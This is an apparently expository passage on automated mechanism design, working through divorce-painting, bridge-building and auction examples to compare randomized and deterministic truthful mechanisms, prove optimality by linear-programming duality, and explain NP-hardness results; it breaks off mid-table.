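Honesty therefore requires $0.8\ge1.8-2.2b$, which means $b\ge5/11\approx0.45$. Burning the painting lowers welfare from 100 to −20, a loss of 120, and both spouses are high types with probability 0.04. The expected loss is $0.04\times120\times\tfrac{5}{11}=2.18$, which leaves an expected welfare of 35.10. The deterministic mechanism has to burn the painting every time both spouses report high, more than twice as often as needed, so its expected loss is 4.8.

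High spouses have no reason to lie here. Honesty is worth about 84.5 to them and claiming to be low is worth 40.

The solver returns a different mechanism. When both report low, the husband gets the painting with probability 25/44 (about 0.57) and the wife with probability 19/44 (about 0.43). When both report high, the painting burns with probability 0.45 and otherwise goes to the husband. Total welfare is the same, because the painting burns just as often and two equally attached spouses add the same amount to the total by receiving it. But the husband now has more to gain from claiming to be high, since he gets the painting whenever it survives two high reports. To keep him honest, the arbitrator must also favour him when both report low. At these probabilities, neither spouse gains or loses by reporting high when their true value is low.

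With the printed, rounded figures, a wife of the low type gets 0.688 from reporting honestly and 0.70 from lying, which is a small example of the rounding problem mentioned earlier.

Solvers often return uneven answers like this, because an even answer scores no better on the objective. In *Evaluation of Automatically Designed Mechanisms*, Jameson, Hackl and Kleinbauer used the method to combine two reviewers' ratings of a conference paper. In one solution, when one reviewer gave a 4 and the other a 5, the result was always the first reviewer's rating. They thought this would be hard to justify to the second reviewer. The arbitrator can avoid the problem by averaging the solver's table with its mirror image, which here restores the coin tosses.

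### Proving that an answer is optimal

The Bayesian calculation assumed that a lone high spouse always gets the painting, so another choice of $x$, $z$ and $b$ might do better. We can settle this without a search by using a method from linear programming. We multiply the constraints by non-negative numbers and add them up to get an upper bound on the objective.

The earlier two-variable example, maximizing $3x+2y$ subject to $2x+2y\le3$ and $x\le1$, shows how to prove that a solution is optimal. Adding the two constraints gives $3x+2y\le4$. The point $x=1$, $y=\tfrac12$ satisfies both constraints and achieves 4, so it is optimal.

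For the Bayesian painting problem, multiply the incentive constraint by $24/11\approx2.1818$ and $x+z\le1$ by 26.9964. The sum is

$$31.36x+14.78z-4.8b\le29.178 .$$

The left side is at least as large as $31.36x-7.04z-4.8b$, because $z$ cannot be negative. So $W\le5.92+29.178=35.098$, and the mechanism above reaches that.

Finding the multipliers means solving another linear program, the dual. Weinberg's *COS 330* (2025) states the general theorem that whenever a linear program has a finite optimum, some choice of multipliers proves that optimum. Knowing the optimal mechanism also narrows the search for multipliers. Conitzer's *Lecture notes 4* explains that a constraint with slack in the solution gets a multiplier of zero, and that the coefficients on the two sides must match exactly for every variable that is positive in the solution.

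### The dominant-strategy optimum

If the only spouse to report high always wins, a low spouse whose partner is also low gets 1 by reporting honestly and 2 by lying. DSIC therefore requires the arbitrator to reduce the payoff from that lie.

There are two ways to do it. Giving the painting to the low partner instead costs 98 in welfare and takes only 2 from the liar, or 49 per unit of deterrence. Burning it costs 120 and takes 12 from the liar, or 10 per unit. Burning is much the cheaper, so $x+z=1$ and the first constraint becomes $2-12z\le1$. That gives

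$$z=\tfrac1{12},\qquad x=\tfrac{11}{12}.$$

An honest low spouse who faces a high partner now never gets the painting and sometimes sees it burned, for an average utility of $-\tfrac{10}{12}$. Lying would lead to the coin toss instead, so the arbitrator must also burn the painting with some probability $b$ when both report high. Setting $1-11b=-\tfrac{10}{12}$ gives $b=\tfrac16$. This is much lower than the 5/11 in the Bayesian mechanism, where burning in this case is the only deterrent to lying.

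Welfare is $5.92+28.747-0.587-0.8=33.28$. To prove that this is the maximum, look for multipliers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ on the two incentive constraints and $\mu$ on $x+z\le1$. All three unknowns are positive, so all three coefficients must match:

$$2\lambda_1+2\lambda_2+\mu=31.36,\qquad -10\lambda_1+12\lambda_2+\mu=-7.04,\qquad -11\lambda_2=-4.8 .$$

The solution is $\lambda_1=3.5636$, $\lambda_2=0.4364$ and $\mu=23.36$. Each constraint has 1 on its right side, so the bound is $5.92+3.5636+0.4364+23.36=33.28$, as required. The neglected constraints on high spouses hold easily. A high spouse gets 90.8 from honesty and 50 from lying when the partner is low, and 40 from honesty and −0.8 from lying when the partner is high.

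Each multiplier also gives the rate at which welfare rises as its constraint is relaxed. If honesty were worth 1.1 instead of 1 to a low spouse facing another low spouse, welfare would rise by about 0.356, a tenth of $\lambda_1$. The same change in the second constraint would add only 0.044. Nearly all the welfare lost to DSIC comes from the case in which both spouses are low.

The same steps reproduce a published solution to a variant. In Conitzer's lecture slides, the museum is worth 1.5 to a low spouse and 40 to a high one, and instead of burning the painting the arbitrator can cut it up and give one spouse the pieces. The spouse who gets the pieces values this at −9, and the other at −10. When both spouses are low, the painting now goes to the museum. When only one reports high, any pieces should go to the low spouse, so that a low spouse who falsely reports high gets the −10. The first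 constraint becomes $2-12z\le1.5$, so the arbitrator cuts up the painting with probability $1/24$, or about 0.04, which matches the solver's figure.

When both report high, an honest low spouse's alternative is worth $-\tfrac{9}{24}=-0.375$. Let $\beta$ be the probability of cutting the painting in that case, and suppose the pieces always go to the same spouse. That spouse must get the whole painting with probability $p$, where $2p-9\beta=-0.375$, and the other must get it with probability $q$, where $2q-10\beta=-0.375$. The three probabilities sum to 1, so $\beta=0.13$, $p=0.40$ and $q=0.47$. The solver gave the same three values.

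### Destroying things in place of charging for them

Other mechanisms without money also use waste. Makihara (2026), in *Robust Mechanism Design on Networks with Externalities*, studies a principal who wants to give a good to whoever values it most, among people who know some of their neighbours' valuations. If two people who each know everyone's valuation contradict each other, the mechanism destroys just enough of the good that the one with the lower valuation prefers to concede. *Mechanism Design for Fair Division* (2012) presents a truthful mechanism that discards some of the goods it divides, and connects the amount discarded to the payments in mechanisms that use money.

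In the painting example, payments prevent lying with a smaller loss of welfare than burning does. A low spouse who lies gains exactly 1 whatever the partner's type, getting 2 instead of 1 against a low partner and 1 instead of 0 against a high one. Suppose the arbitrator charges a fee of 1 for reporting "high" and burns nothing. The fee cancels the gain from lying and barely matters to a high spouse, so telling the truth is a dominant strategy. Each spouse pays with probability 0.2, so if the money leaves the couple, welfare falls by only 0.4, to 36.88. Conitzer's slides report the same optimum under BIC, in units that multiply each utility by 100 and add 1,000. If each spouse's fee goes to the other spouse, no welfare is lost and the total stays at 37.28.

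The solver's deterministic DSIC mechanism with payments, which also loses 0.4, amounts to offering the wife the painting at a fixed price of 2. If she reports "high", she gets it and pays; otherwise the husband keeps it. His report has no effect.

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism charges two high spouses 50 each, two low spouses 1 each, and a lone high spouse 2. When the types match, the payments equal the painting's whole value. The couple keeps something only when the types differ, so the expected welfare is $0.32\times98=31.36$, less than the 33.28 from sometimes burning the painting.

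Hartline and Roughgarden (2008), in *Optimal Mechanism Design and Money Burning*, analyse this trade-off for computer systems, which often cannot collect money but can delay a user's traffic or demand useless computation. Suppose two users value access at $v_1\ge v_2$. A second-price auction with wasted payments leaves them $v_1-v_2$ in total, and a free coin toss leaves them $(v_1+v_2)/2$ on average, so the toss is better when $v_1<3v_2$. For auctions of identical units, they prove that the loss from wasted payments is at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of participants. With no payments of any kind, the loss can grow in proportion to that number.

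Whether burning money can help agents who can pay each other, as the spouses could with the fee, depends on the kind of mechanism. Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker (2026) show this in *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* for a sale between one seller and one buyer with independent values, where the buyer may pay more than the seller receives but never less. Under BIC, the designer can always return the excess to the traders without reducing their expected utility, so burning money never helps. It doesn't help in a deterministic DSIC mechanism either, but in a randomized DSIC mechanism it can increase the traders' gains by an arbitrarily large factor.

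Their explanation is close to the one for the painting. Suppose a mechanism trades when both values are low and when both are high, and the buyer's value in the low case is below the seller's value in the high case. The mechanism must then also trade when the seller's value is low and the buyer's is high. If it is deterministic, the buyer in this third case pays too little to cover what the seller must receive. A randomized mechanism can trade with slightly higher probability in this case than in the other two, and the high price for the extra probability covers the shortfall.

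### The bridge

Two agents may build a bridge that costs 6, and their payments must cover the cost. Agent 1 values it at 1 with probability 0.4 and at 10 with probability 0.6. Agent 2 values it at 2 with probability 0.6 and at 11 with probability 0.4. They should build unless both values are low, since the bridge is then worth only 3 in total. Following this rule would yield an expected surplus of 6.72. The mechanism must satisfy ex post IR, and the objective counts any money collected beyond the cost as a loss.

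We start with DSIC. The difficult case is when agent 1 is low and agent 2 is high. Let $p$ be the probability of building in that case, and suppose the agents always build when agent 1 is high. Payments are again averages over the draw, so in each case they must total at least 6 times the probability of building.

When agent 1 is high and agent 2 low, agent 2 will pay at most 2. If agent 2 turns out to be high, the bridge still goes up, so agent 2 would claim to be low rather than pay more than 2. Agent 1 must then find the other 4, which leaves a surplus of 6. If agent 1 claimed to be low instead, the agents would build with probability $p$ and agent 1 would pay at most $p$, because a true low type wouldn't pay more. The lie is therefore worth at least $10p-p=9p$, and honesty requires

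$$9p\le6,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\le\tfrac23 .$$

The solver's mechanism builds the bridge with probability 0.67 in this case and always builds it when agent 1 is high. In the first case the average payments are 0.67 and 3.33, or 1 and 5 when the bridge is built, and no money is wasted.

Could the agents build more often here by building less often elsewhere? Let $r$ be the probability of building when only agent 1 is high, and $q$ the probability when both are. The same reasoning gives $10q-t_1\ge9p$ and $11q-t_2\ge9r$, where $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the payments when both are high. These must total at least $6q$, so adding the inequalities gives

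$$9p+9r\le15q .$$

The expected surplus is at most $0.96p+2.16r+3.6q$. Adding 0.10667 times the constraint, 1.2 times $r\le1$ and 5.2 times $q\le1$ gives $0.96p+2.16r+3.6q\le6.4$. The solver's mechanism attains 6.4, so it is optimal. Raising $p$ would mean lowering $r$ by the same amount, and the case $r$ applies to, with only agent 1 high, is more than twice as likely. A deterministic mechanism can choose only one of the two cases, and its best surplus is 5.76.

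Under BIC the solver builds in every case where it should, and the surplus is the full 6.72. These are its payments, with agent 1's first:

| | Agent 2 low | Agent 2 high |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 low | no bridge, 0 and 0 | 0 and 6 |
| Agent 1 high | 4 and 2 | 0.67 and 5.33 |

If agent 1 has a high value and lies, his expected payoff is $0.4\times10=4$, because he gets the bridge and pays nothing when agent 2's value is high, and the bridge isn't built otherwise. If he tells the truth, his expected payoff is $0.6\times6+0.4\times9.33=7.33$. A high-value agent 2 expects 5.4 whether he lies or tells the truth.

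BIC succeeds because agent 1 would lose a surplus of 6 by lying when agent 2 is low, since the bridge would then not be built. DSIC requires a separate inequality for the case where agent 2 is high, so that loss can't offset the gain from lying there. Under BIC, agent 1 doesn't know whether agent 2 is low or high, so the possible loss in the low case makes up for the possible gain in the high case.

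Economists had proved that no single mechanism, applied to all settings where agents value money in the usual way, can always make the efficient choice, balance the budget and leave every participant willing to take part. Sandholm points out that the bridge mechanism does all three, which is possible because it only has to work in this one setting.

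## Why the problem is hard when the mechanism may not randomize

For both the painting and the bridge, the best randomized DSIC mechanism beats every deterministic one. A designer who must avoid randomizing can keep the linear program and also require every probability $p(i,j,k)$ to be 0 or 1, so that each cell of the table holds a single outcome. Payments may still take any value, so the result is a mixed-integer program, in which only some variables must be whole numbers.

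The new program has no more variables than the old one, but nobody knows a fast way to solve it in general. With two agents, ten types each and five outcomes, there are $5^{100}$, or about $10^{70}$, deterministic tables. The difficulty comes from where the truthful ones lie in the region that a linear program searches. The number of tables alone doesn't make the problem hard, since that region can also have an enormous number of corners and a linear program can still be solved quickly.

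### A triangle with one corner cut off

Conitzer and Sandholm give an example small enough to draw. Agent 1 has two equally likely types, A and B. Agent 2 has only one type, so it has nothing to report, and DSIC and BIC are equivalent.

| Outcome | Agent 1, type A | Agent 1, type B | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $o_1$ | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| $o_2$ | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| $o_3$ | 0 | 0 | 4 |

A designer who knew agent 1's type would pick $o_3$ for A and $o_1$ for B, for an average welfare of 6. But type A gets nothing from $o_3$ and would claim to be B to get 1. A deterministic designer who keeps $o_1$ for type B therefore has to pick $o_2$ for type A, which gives $\tfrac12(2+8)=5$. Giving up $o_1$ for type B is worse, because welfare is then at most 4 for either type.

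If the mechanism tosses a coin between $o_2$ and $o_3$ for type A, the agent expects 1 whether it is honest or lies, so it has no reason to lie. Welfare for type A averages 3, and the overall average rises to 5.5.

To see this geometrically, keep $o_1$ for type B, and let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities of $o_2$ and $o_3$ for type A. The remaining probability, $1-x-y$, goes to $o_1$. Type A's expected utility is $1+x-y$ from reporting honestly and 1 from lying, so truthfulness requires $x\ge y$. Welfare for type A is $1+x+3y$.

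Without the truthfulness constraint, the possible values of $(x,y)$ form a triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Each corner is a deterministic choice, and the best is $(0,1)$. The constraint cuts the triangle in half along the line $x=y$. This removes $(0,1)$ and creates a new corner at $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, the coin toss, which is now the best point.

In larger problems too, every deterministic truthful mechanism is a corner of the permitted region, but the incentive constraints also create corners that randomize between outcomes, and the best corner may be one of these. An average of two truthful tables is truthful, so an algorithm can move in a straight line from any permitted table to a better one, improving the objective all the way. An algorithm restricted to deterministic tables can't do this, because the average of two different ones contains a probability of ½. Deterministic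 tables are isolated points, and finding a good one gives little indication of where a better one might be.

*Eliciting Information from Opposing Factions* (2022) studies a principal who chooses between two actions after hearing from two opposed parties with private signals. For almost all signal probabilities, the only deterministic BIC mechanisms are the two that ignore the reports. This is easy to check if each side always wants the same action. BIC then requires that a side's report not change the probability of the action it wants. Suppose the other side has two signals, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. In a deterministic mechanism, the probability of an action given one report is 0, 0.3, 0.7 or 1, depending on which of the other side's signals lead to it. Two reports can give the same probability only if the same signals lead to the action after both, so the report has no effect. All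 other corners of the set of BIC mechanisms randomize. When the signals are independent, they do so for few pairs of reports. With ten signals on each side, a corner randomizes for at most 18 of the 100 pairs.

Rounding the linear program's answer to zeros and ones doesn't solve the problem either. In the three-outcome example, rounding the coin toss to $o_3$ makes type A lie. *Pricing Randomized Allocations* (Briest, Chawla and colleagues, 2009) describes the same problem in selling, where a slight change in one lottery can make a buyer switch to another at a different price, causing a huge change in revenue.

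### Turning a graph into a mechanism

Conitzer and Sandholm prove in Theorem 1 that the deterministic problem is NP-complete for two agents, DSIC and social welfare. The proof translates the independent set problem, which is also NP-complete, into mechanism design. An independent set is a set of vertices in a graph with no edge between any two of them, and the problem is to decide whether a graph has an independent set of $K$ vertices. We illustrate the translation on a graph with vertices 1, 2 and 3 and edges 1–2 and 2–3, whose largest independent set is $\{1,3\}$.

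Each agent has one type per vertex, all equally likely, so the table has nine cells. Each cell has its own outcomes:

- If both agents have the same vertex, there is a "high" outcome worth 2 to each and a "low" outcome worth 1 to each. Picking "high" stands for putting the vertex in the set.
- If their vertices share an edge, there are two outcomes. One gives 45 to agent 1 and 1 to agent 2, and the other does the reverse.
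- If their vertices are different and share no edge, there is one outcome, worth 2 to each.

The high outcomes are worth 2 to both agents whatever their types. From any other outcome, agent 1 gets −45 if the outcome belongs to a different row from its true type, and agent 2 gets −45 if the outcome belongs to a different column from its true type. Here 45 is $5n^2$ for a graph with $n=3$ vertices.

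The designer must reach an expected welfare of $(198+2K)/9$. An edge cell contributes 46 if the mechanism picks one of that cell's own outcomes and at most 4 otherwise. If the mechanism picks any other outcome in even one of the four edge cells, the total is at most 162. To reach the goal, the mechanism must therefore favour one agent over the other in each edge cell.

Now suppose the mechanism picks "high" for both vertex 1 and vertex 2, which share an edge. When agent 1 has vertex 1 and agent 2 has vertex 2, one of them gets a utility of only 1. If it is agent 2, it can report vertex 1, so that the reports match, the mechanism picks the high outcome for vertex 1, and agent 2 gets 2. If it is agent 1, it can get 2 in the same way by reporting vertex 2. So a truthful deterministic mechanism cannot pick "high" for two adjacent vertices.

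It can do so for vertices 1 and 3. In each edge cell, the large payoff goes to the agent whose vertex is not in the set, because that agent could otherwise gain by lying. These are the utilities, with agent 1's first:

| | Agent 2: vertex 1 | Agent 2: vertex 2 | Agent 2: vertex 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: vertex 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 45 | 2, 2 |
| Agent 1: vertex 2 | 45, 1 | 1, 1 | 45, 1 |
| Agent 1: vertex 3 | 2, 2 | 1, 45 | 2, 2 |

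The total is 202, which is the goal for $K=2$. Reaching the goal for $K=3$ would take an independent set of three vertices, which this graph doesn't have.

The translation works for any graph. It needs $n$ types per agent and at most $2n^2$ outcomes, so the mechanism problem isn't much larger than the graph. A fast algorithm for finding the best deterministic mechanism would therefore give a fast algorithm for independent set, and so for every problem in NP.

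A randomized mechanism avoids the difficulty by tossing a fair coin in each edge cell. Each agent then expects 23 there, far more than the 2 it could get by lying, so the mechanism can pick "high" for all three vertices. The total is 204, the maximum even for a mechanism that knew the types. The same table is optimal for every graph, so solving the linear program gives no information about independent sets.

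### Knapsacks and a single reporting agent

Theorem 2 gives the same result for BIC, using the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable items whose total weight stays within a limit. Agent 1 has one type per item, with probability proportional to the item's weight. Agent 2 has two types, X and Y. When agent 2 has type X, the mechanism either packs agent 1's item, which benefits agent 1, or leaves it out, which benefits agent 2. The payoffs are set so that type X has an incentive to report truthfully only if the packed items are within the weight limit, and so that welfare rises with their value. A randomized mechanism could in effect pack half an item by packing it with probability 1/2, and the knapsack problem is easy when items are divisible, because one can take them in decreasing order of value per unit of weight and cut the last one to fit.

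The problem is hard even when only one agent has private information. Theorem 37 in Conitzer's thesis shows this for a mechanism that maximizes welfare without payments, where one agent reports a type and everyone knows the other's preferences. The proof starts from the problem of setting variables to true or false so that as few as possible of a list of clauses, such as "a or not b", are true.

The reporting agent has a type for each variable and a type for each clause. A variable type strongly prefers outcomes that set its variable, to either true or false. A clause type gets 1 from any outcome that makes its clause true, or from an outcome of its own. A bonus outcome gives the other agent 2 and the reporting agent nothing, so the designer wants to choose it for as many clause types as possible. But if the mechanism sets variable a to true, a clause type whose clause contains "a" can get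 1 by reporting variable a, and will do so rather than accept the bonus outcome. The designer can therefore use the bonus outcome only for false clauses, and the best mechanism is given by the assignment with the fewest true clauses.

Every assignment satisfies exactly three of the four clauses "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b" and "not a or not b", so welfare averages 1.25 over the clause types. If the designer tosses a coin for each variable, a clause type who lies has an expected utility of only ½. The designer can match that utility by giving each clause type its own outcome half the time and the bonus outcome the other half, which raises average welfare to 1.5.

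When only one agent reports, DSIC and BIC are equivalent, and so are the two kinds of IR. This proof therefore covers every combination of these constraints, for any fixed number of agents.

Payments remove the difficulty when the objective is welfare and payments don't count as a loss, because the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism is then optimal and easy to compute. The thesis proves that the deterministic problem is NP-complete for a designer who maximizes payments, and for some other objectives even when payments are available. In Conitzer's *Open problem*, which he first prepared for a 2015 research programme, the agents' payments must sum to zero and the mechanism must be deterministic, DSIC and ex post IR. Nobody knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm can find the highest-welfare mechanism that meets these conditions.

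Later papers prove hardness in narrower settings. In *On the Complexity of Dynamic Mechanism Design*, Papadimitriou, Pierrakos and colleagues (2014) consider a seller who offers one buyer an item now and another later. Finding the best deterministic mechanism is NP-hard, but linear programming finds the best randomized one, even with many bidders and periods. In *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification*, Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2021) prove that finding the best deterministic mechanism is also NP-hard with one agent, three outcomes and single-peaked preferences when each type can imitate only certain others.

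Finding a nearly optimal deterministic mechanism may be no easier than finding an optimal one. *Complexity of Auctions with Interdependence* (2026) studies auctions in which a bidder's value depends on what other bidders know. It proves that with four bidders, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee finding a truthful deterministic rule within any constant factor of the optimum, even when a perfect rule exists.

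### Why randomizing must sometimes help

Conitzer and Sandholm point out that their complexity results imply that lotteries raise welfare in some settings, unless P = NP. Every deterministic mechanism is also a randomized one, so randomizing can't lower the best achievable welfare. If randomizing never raised it either, the best deterministic welfare would always equal the linear program's optimal value. One could then answer an NP-complete question by solving a linear program, so P would equal NP.

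The indirect argument doesn't identify a setting where lotteries help or show how much they help. The three-outcome example proves directly that they can help, without assuming that P and NP are different. But the indirect argument also applies to any restricted class of problems where the deterministic version is NP-complete and the randomized version is a small linear program. If P and NP are different, lotteries must help somewhere in each such class.

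Lotteries can help a great deal even when the best deterministic mechanism is easy to find. Zhang and colleagues give an example with two types that both value three outcomes at 1, 2 and 3. The principal must give the middle outcome to the first type but not to the second, and any violation has infinite cost. A deterministic truthful mechanism has to give both types the same outcome, so its cost is infinite. A randomized mechanism can instead give the second type a coin toss between the top and bottom outcomes. Both types value the coin toss at 2, the same as the middle outcome, so neither has a reason to lie, and the cost is zero. When all types share the same preferences, as they do here, Zhang and colleagues' algorithm finds the best deterministic truthful mechanism in polynomial time by computing a minimum cut in a network.

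### Selling two items to one buyer

Lotteries can also raise revenue. In an example from Conitzer's thesis, a seller has items A and B and one buyer of unknown type:

| Type | Probability | Value for A | Value for B | Value for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| β | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| αβ | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The seller would like to charge the flexible type αβ 0.75 and the other two types 1. A deterministic seller must give type αβ a specific item, say A. Type α can then claim to be flexible and get A for 0.75, so the seller can't charge α more than that. Revenue is $0.3(0.75)+0.3(1)+0.4(0.75)=0.825$. Refusing to serve the flexible type would bring in only 0.6.

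A seller who may randomize can give the flexible type αβ item A with probability 0.75 and B with probability 0.25. This type doesn't care which it gets, so it still pays 0.75. If type α pretended to be flexible, it would pay 0.75 for something worth 0.75 to it on average, so it would gain nothing. Revenue is 0.9, which is the buyer's entire expected value, so no mechanism that satisfies IR can do better.

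The example needs two items because, as Briest and colleagues prove, lotteries bring in no more than the best single price when there is one item and one buyer. Suppose a seller offers half a chance of the item for 1 and the item for certain for 3. A buyer takes the half chance if the item is worth between 2 and 4 to them, and the certain item if it is worth more. The seller would earn the same on average by drawing a price of 2 or 4 at random, so one of those two prices does at least as well as the menu. A deterministic auction also matches the best randomized one when two bidders compete for a single item, according to *Optimal Deterministic Auctions with Correlated Priors* (2010).

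With more items, the gain can be much larger than the 9% here. Briest and colleagues prove that when a buyer wants only one item and there are five or more kinds, the best lotteries can earn more than the best item prices by any factor. *The power of randomness in Bayesian optimal mechanism design* (2010) reports that the gap is small when the buyer's values for different items are only weakly correlated. Linear programming finds the best lotteries, but under a further complexity assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm finds item prices that earn within any constant factor of the best possible prices.

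These results depend on each buyer taking only one lottery. If buyers can take several, they can get an item almost for certain by repeatedly buying a cheap lottery that offers a half chance of it. The advantage of lotteries over item prices then grows at most with the logarithm of the number of items, and the best lotteries become hard to approximate too.

### When people will not accept a lottery

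Lotteries are unacceptable for some decisions. Zhang and colleagues find it hard to imagine a university admitting students at random. Walsh (2023), in *Mechanisms that Play a Game, not Toss a Coin*, describes helping to update a multinational organ-matching system. German prosecutors had investigated transplant centres in 2012 after doctors falsified the severity of patients' illnesses, and donations fell by about 30% the next year. The updated mechanism had to be deterministic so that auditors could check it.

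Walsh also notes that it is inherently difficult to show that a one-off random decision was fair. A court reviewing such a decision could learn the odds from the published table, but it could not confirm from a single result that the draw followed them.

The objection is weaker where people choose the lottery themselves. *The power of randomness in Bayesian optimal mechanism design* gives the example of Priceline, a travel website that sold airline tickets without disclosing the carrier or the time of travel until after the sale. The flexible buyer above gets something close to this.

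To address the worry that the draw is rigged, Walsh proposes that the agents generate the randomness themselves. In the Bayesian mechanism for the painting, the arbitrator burns it with probability 5/11 when both spouses report "high". The arbitrator could have each spouse secretly write down a whole number from 0 to 10, add the two numbers, divide by 11 and burn the painting if the remainder is below 5. If either spouse picks uniformly at random, every remainder is equally likely whatever the other does. If both do so, neither can gain by picking another way. Anyone can check the arithmetic afterwards. But a spouse who learned the other's number could choose the result, so a DSIC mechanism that uses this method loses its dominant-strategy guarantee.

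None of this helps if the people affected reject any use of randomness. The designer then has to accept the lower objective value of the best deterministic mechanism.

### Solving small cases exactly

NP-completeness concerns how the work grows with the size of the problem, and small deterministic problems are still solvable. The standard method for a mixed-integer program, called branch and bound, repeatedly solves the linear program. On the three-outcome example it works like this:

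1. Ignore the 0-or-1 requirement and solve the linear program. The value is 5.5, and no deterministic mechanism can beat it. Type A gets $o_2$ with probability ½, which the requirement forbids.
2. Set that probability to 1 and solve again. The value is 5, and every probability is now 0 or 1, so this is a valid deterministic mechanism.
3. Set the probability to 0 instead and solve again. The value is 4.5, so nothing in this branch can beat 5, and the search ends.

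In the worst case the number of branches doubles with each variable, but the bounds often eliminate most of them. Conitzer and Sandholm's solver needed 0.02 seconds or less for random problems with two agents, four types per agent and four outcomes.

Solving both programs also shows exactly how much expected revenue the seller loses by avoiding lotteries, which may be none. In one of the thesis's auctions, two items are for sale to three bidders with eight types each. The solver's best randomized auction sometimes draws the winner at random, but the best deterministic auction has the same expected revenue, 5.434.

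When only one agent reports and there are no payments, the thesis gives a faster method. A deterministic truthful mechanism is equivalent to a menu, a set of outcomes from which the agent takes its favourite, breaking ties in the designer's favour. The designer can therefore search over menus instead of tables. With 20 outcomes and 30 types, there are about a million menus, compared with about $10^{39}$ tables. On random problems, this search was much faster than CPLEX 8.0. The difference was smaller on bartering problems, in which one party sets the rules for swapping goods with another, and Conitzer thought CPLEX might be faster on larger ones.

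## What changes between two and three bidders in a single-item auction

The proof that deterministic design is NP-complete for two agents relied on outcomes tailored to each pair of types. A single-item auction leaves less room for this, because each bidder's type is a single number, the most they would pay, and the only outcomes are selling to one of the bidders or keeping the item. With two bidders, a computer can find the best deterministic auction in polynomial time, and that auction earns as much as the best randomized one. With three bidders, a randomized auction can earn more, and finding the best deterministic auction is NP-hard.

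Both differences appear only when the bidders' values are correlated. For example, two collectors who follow the same fashions may both value a painting highly or both value it little. Myerson proved that when values are independent, some deterministic auction earns the most revenue, whatever the number of bidders.

The auctions here satisfy dominant-strategy truthfulness (DSIC) and ex post individual rationality (IR). Ex post IR matters more than usual when values are correlated. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in the 1980s that a seller who needs only ex interim IR can then often collect the bidders' entire expected value, but their auctions may charge a bidder far more than the item is worth to them.

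### A program sized by the prior's list

Dobzinski, Fu and Kleinberg (2010), in *Optimal Auctions with Correlated Bidders are Easy*, assume an explicit prior, which lists the possible type profiles and their probabilities. Suppose the list has three entries:

| Bidder 1's value | Bidder 2's value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.5 |

The profile (4, 10) is not on the list, but the auction still needs a rule for it. When bidder 2's value is 10, bidder 1's is always 3, yet bidder 1 could bid 4, and would if the auction gave them the item for free at (4, 10).

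The program therefore works with a longer list $T$. It contains every profile that results from a listed one when a single bidder switches to another of their own listed values, or to 0. For each bidder $i$ and each profile $v$ in $T$, the unknowns are the probability $x_i(v)$ of winning and the average payment $\pi_i(v)$. The seller maximizes

$$\sum_{v\ \text{listed}}P(v)\sum_i \pi_i(v)$$

subject to

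$$\sum_i x_i(v)\le 1,\qquad x_i(v)\ge0,\qquad \pi_i(v)\ge0,\qquad \pi_i(0,v_{-i})=0,$$

$$x_i(v)\,v_i-\pi_i(v)\;\ge\;x_i(v_i',v_{-i})\,v_i-\pi_i(v_i',v_{-i}).$$

A bidder who bids 0 pays nothing, so the last inequality also ensures IR. The winner pays $\pi_i(v)/x_i(v)$, which is never more than their bid, and losers pay nothing.

In the example, the best revenue is 6.5. The seller offers bidder 1 the item for 3 when bidder 2 bids 5, and sells it to bidder 2 for 10 when bidder 2 bids 10. Bidder 2 always values the item more than bidder 1 does, but if bidder 2 could buy it for 5 by bidding 5, they would do so even when it is worth 10 to them.

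The mechanism must also handle bids outside $T$. If the other bidders' bids appear together on the prior's list, a bidder gets their favourite among the options the program offers against those bids. Otherwise they get nothing. For example, if bidder 1 bids 3.5 and bidder 2 bids 5, bidder 1 is offered the item for 3 and takes it. Bidder 2 gets nothing because no listed profile has a rival bid of 3.5.

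The auction can't sell the item twice. If two bidders both faced listed rival bids, each bidder's bid would be one of their own listed values, so the profile would belong to $T$, where the program limits the total probability to 1. The auction also remains truthful, because bidders can't change the bids they face.

With $n$ bidders and a list of $L$ profiles, $T$ has at most about $nL^2$ entries. Ten bidders and 100 listed profiles give at most 100,000 entries and two million unknowns, whereas a table of every combination of the bidders' values could have $10^{20}$ cells. The size of the program is therefore polynomial in $L$ for any number of bidders, although $L$ itself can be very large.

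### One random number for two bidders

The linear program may return a lottery. For example, at bids of 8 and 6, bidder 1 might win with probability 0.6 and bidder 2 with probability 0.3. Dobzinski and colleagues show how to carry out any such two-bidder lottery as a random draw among deterministic auctions.

The seller draws one number $r$ uniformly between 0 and 1. Bidder 1 wins if $r\le x_1$, and bidder 2 wins if $1-r<x_2$. With $x_1=0.6$ and $x_2=0.3$, bidder 1 wins when $r$ is at most 0.6, bidder 2 wins when $r$ is above 0.7, and the seller keeps the item otherwise. Bidder 1's winning range starts at 0 and bidder 2's ends at 1, so the program's constraint $x_1+x_2\le 1$ ensures that they don't overlap.

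To set the prices, we need to know how a bidder's chances depend on their own bid. Adding the incentive constraints for two values $v_i$ and $v_i'$ gives $(x_i-x_i')(v_i-v_i')\ge0$, so a higher bid never lowers the chance of winning. Suppose that bidder 1, facing a bid of 6, wins with probability 0.2 by bidding 5 and 0.6 by bidding 8, for average payments of 1 and 4.2. Once $r$ is fixed, there are three cases:

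- If $r$ is at most 0.2, either bid wins, and the price is $1/0.2=5$.
- If $r$ is between 0.2 and 0.6, only the bid of 8 wins, and the price is the extra payment divided by the extra probability, $3.2/0.4=8$.
- If $r$ is above 0.6, neither bid wins.

The price depends on $r$ and the rival's bid. Bidder 1's own bid only determines whether they buy at that price, so bidding truthfully is optimal.

Suppose bidder 2, facing a bid of 8, wins with probability 0.1 by bidding 4 and 0.3 by bidding 6, for average payments of 0.4 and 1.6. At bids of 8 and 6, the result is:

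| Value of $r$ | Winner | Price |
|---|---|---|
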